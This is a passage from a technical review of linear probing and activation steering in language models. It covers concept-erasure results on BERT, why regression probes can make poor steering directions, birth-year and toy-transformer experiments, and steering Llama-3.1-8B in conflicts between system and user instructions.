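| Property removed | Method | Projections | Accuracy after removal | Accuracy after random projections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic dependency | Iterative nullspace | 779 | 9% | 5% |
| Syntactic dependency | Mean projection | 41 | 79% | 94% |
| Syntactic dependency | LEACE | 41 | 87% | 94% |
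| Detailed part of speech | Iterative nullspace | 765 | 15% | 5% |
| Detailed part of speech | Mean projection | 45 | 65% | 94% |
| Detailed part of speech | LEACE | 45 | 71% | 94% |
| Broad part of speech | Iterative nullspace | 240 | 73% | 90% |
| Broad part of speech | Mean projection | 12 | 87% | 94% |
| Broad part of speech | LEACE | 12 | 90% | 94% |

All three methods removed most of what a linear probe could detect. For the detailed parts of speech, a new probe's accuracy fell from about 90% to between 11% and 17%, close to the 13% it would get by always guessing the most common class. For the first two properties, iterative projection reduced BERT's accuracy less than random projections did, so we can't conclude from that drop that BERT uses them. After mean projection or LEACE, BERT's accuracy was well below the random control for both properties.

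Dobrzeniecka and colleagues then added the correct grammatical labels back to the activations. Accuracy returned to about 97% for both mean-based methods on all three properties. After iterative projection, accuracy reached only 87% for syntactic dependency and 92% for detailed part of speech, which suggests that the procedure had removed other useful information.

We would expect this many projections if removing each classifier direction left part of the difference between the means behind. However, the classifiers were support vector machines, not logistic regressions. The experiment also tested only erasing a concept, so it supports δ as the right direction to remove but does not show that adding δ has the largest effect.

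### Weight on directions the model does not use

A probe can also steer badly because of how regression treats directions with little variance. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) studies this in linear regression, where the target is a number such as a year of birth.

First centre the activations and the target, then describe each activation by its principal components, which are uncorrelated across the dataset. Ridge regression minimises the squared prediction error plus λ times the squared length of the weight vector. Because the components are uncorrelated, the weight on each one can be found separately. For a component with value zⱼ and target fⱼ in example j, it minimises

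Σⱼ (wzⱼ − fⱼ)² + λw²

Setting the derivative to zero gives w(Σⱼ zⱼ² + λ) = Σⱼ zⱼfⱼ. Dividing by the number of examples n gives

w = covariance / (variance + λ/n)

where the covariance is between the component and the target.

In a sample of size n, a component with no true relation to the target will still have a chance covariance with it of about σσ_f/√n, where σ and σ_f are the standard deviations of the component and the target. Without a penalty, the component's weight is this covariance divided by σ², or about σ_f/(σ√n), which grows without limit as σ shrinks. With a penalty, the denominator is at least λ/n, so the weight tends to zero as σ does.

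The next table applies the formula to three invented components, with 8,000 examples and a target whose standard deviation is 1. The useful component has a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.5 with the target. The quiet and loud components have standard deviations of 0.001 and 160, and each covaries with the target only as much as is typical by chance.

| Component | Covariance with target | Weight at λ = 0 | Weight at λ = 10,000 | Relative weight as λ grows without limit |
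|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet, unused | 0.00001 | 11 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Useful | 1 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1 |
| Loud, unused | 1.8 | 0.00007 | 0.00007 | 1.8 |

Without a penalty, the quiet component accounts for more than 99.9% of the squared length of the weight vector. It hardly affects the predictions, because its weight of 11 times a typical value of 0.001 contributes only 0.011, compared with 0.5 from the useful component. But a step of length 1 along the weight vector moves the activation by only 0.02 along the useful component, so the vector is a poor steering direction even though the probe classifies well.

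This also weakens the objection about a known readout. Two weight vectors can give almost the same scores while pointing in very different directions, because weight on a component of the activations that varies little barely affects the scores. Even if a model's readout of a concept is as accurate as the probe, it may be nearly orthogonal to the probe's weights.

### Birth years and a toy transformer

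Emneby and colleagues tested the theory on Llama-2-7B with prompts of the form "{name} was born in 19". They fitted probes to the person's true year of birth, using 8,000 activations with 4,096 coordinates each. To test a direction, they took two people and replaced the component of the first person's activation along that direction with the second person's. The intervention loss is the mean squared difference, in decades, between the decade the model then predicted on average and the second person's actual decade of birth.

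For comparison, they used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction on the results of such swaps instead of on decoding accuracy. They ran similar tests on a small transformer that predicts sequences from a process with three hidden states. The network has to track the probability of each state, and the correct prediction for any set of probabilities is known exactly.

| Model | Direction | Probe error | Intervention loss | Angle from swap-trained direction |
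|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Unpenalised probe | 0.067 | 13.7 | 85° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge probe | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26° |
| Llama-2-7B | Trained on swaps | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |
| Toy transformer | Unpenalised probe | 0.00009 | 0.21 | 90° |
| Toy transformer | Ridge probe | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 29° |
| Toy transformer | Trained on swaps | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0° |

On Llama, a loss of 13.7 is the same as making no intervention. The ridge probe nearly halved the loss to 7.1, which still corresponds to a typical error of 2.7 decades. Emneby and colleagues chose the ridge penalty by its intervention loss on the same data, which slightly favours that probe, but they tried only about a dozen penalties, so this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

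On Llama, a held-out test would have revealed that the unpenalised probe was overfitting. On an 80–20 split, its error rose from 0.05 on the training data to 0.38 on new data, while the ridge probe's error rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. On the toy transformer, choosing the probe with the lower held-out error would have selected the worse steering direction. The unpenalised probe had a held-out error of 0.00043, against 0.0049 for the ridge probe, yet steering with it did almost nothing.

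Chance covariance cannot explain the toy result, because the main analysis used every possible sequence of up to eight symbols. Some low-variance directions must have carried information about the target that the network did not use. The example may be extreme, though, because a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ accounted for 92% of the probe's squared weight, and variation that small could be rounding error.

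Step length affects these tests too. On Llama, the activations varied about 13 times less along the unpenalised direction than along the ridge direction, so the swaps moved them less. Emneby and colleagues kept the swaps to values that occur naturally, because unnatural activations can trigger computations that the model never normally uses. On the toy transformer, the steps were the shortest that would change the probe's prediction by a chosen amount, and large weights make such steps very short. The unpenalised directions had almost no effect at these step sizes, but longer steps might work.

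Directions that have no effect alone might still work in combination, so they also ran the alignment search on Llama within the 100 components with the most weight in the unpenalised probe. The search found no effective direction there.

### Why an intermediate penalty can steer best

On Llama, as the penalty λ grew, the ridge direction turned towards the swap-trained direction and then away from it, and intervention loss was lowest at an intermediate λ. When λ is very large, the weights are proportional to the covariance with the target, which is the continuous equivalent of δ. That direction was therefore not the best one for steering birth years.

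The last column of the table of invented components suggests a reason. With a very large penalty, variance no longer affects the weights, and the high-variance component gets the most weight because its chance covariance is large. Llama's activations contain such a component, with a variance of 25,570, and the best ridge direction gave it little weight. A moderate penalty suppresses both low-variance and high-variance components. Collecting more data also helps, because chance covariance falls in proportion to 1/√n, but more data would not remove a high-variance confound.

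This agrees with the sentiment experiments by Sadeghi and Becker, in which directions between the probe and δ sometimes steered better than either. Emneby and colleagues recommend trying a range of penalties and keeping the one with the best intervention results. Choosing the direction with the most variance would not work, because variance keeps rising with λ after steering starts to get worse.

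### How far this extends to logistic regression

Emneby and colleagues developed the theory for continuous targets and note that most probes use logistic regression. The formula holds when the target is a label of 0 or 1, so it covers ridge regression used as a classifier. Logistic regression has no such simple formula, but parts of the argument still apply to it.

With an L2 penalty of strength α, the fitted weights equal the average of (yᵢ − pᵢ)hᵢ divided by α. Each error yᵢ − pᵢ is at most 1 in size, so the weight on a component with standard deviation σ cannot exceed σ/α. A low-variance component must therefore have a small weight, as in ridge regression.

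Without a penalty, the result depends on whether the classes overlap. If they do and there are many more examples than dimensions, the standard formula for sampling error implies that weights arising by chance have a size of about 1/(σ√(nv)), where v is the average of p(1 − p). These weights grow as σ shrinks, as they do in unpenalised linear regression. If the classes are separable, the maximum-margin limit keeps the weight vector short, which limits large weights on components with small σ. The theory therefore does not directly apply to the most common case, where there are few examples and many dimensions.

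Standardising the activations removes much of the penalty's protection against large weights on low-variance coordinates. The limit on every standardised coordinate's weight is 1/α. On the original scale the limit is 1/(αs), where s is the coordinate's original standard deviation, so it grows as s shrinks.

*RAPTOR*, which tunes its penalty for validation accuracy, standardises in this way. Its directions were fairly stable. When a fifth of the data was repeatedly removed at random, the median cosine similarity between refitted directions was 0.90, compared with 0.81 for logistic regression with a fixed penalty. Differences of means were more stable on average but about 7 percentage points less accurate across layers. As a next step, Emneby and colleagues suggest choosing a logistic probe's penalty by its steering effect instead.

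*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) both supports and complicates the explanation. The study gave Llama-3.1-8B conflicting instructions, such as JSON in the system prompt and plain prose in the user message, and fitted probes to predict which instruction the model would follow. At their best layers, δ had a balanced accuracy of 0.81, penalised logistic regression 0.92, and δ corrected by the inverse covariance 0.97.

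They then steered the model on four of these conflicts. Without steering, 13.2% of its coherent responses followed the system prompt. The covariance-corrected direction, which separated the classes best, raised this to only 15.6% and caused refusals and repetition. Its regularisation was just 10⁻⁶, so a large weight on low-variance directions is a plausible cause.

But an average of four logistic-regression directions, one for each conflict, raised the share to 53.0%. At a lower strength, the average reached 39.5%, while the individual directions reached between 11% and 26%. Averaging may cancel what is specific to each conflict, such as features of JSON or verb tense, and keep what the conflicts share. Balp-Straffon and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also did not steer with the plain difference of means, δ, which might have worked better still.
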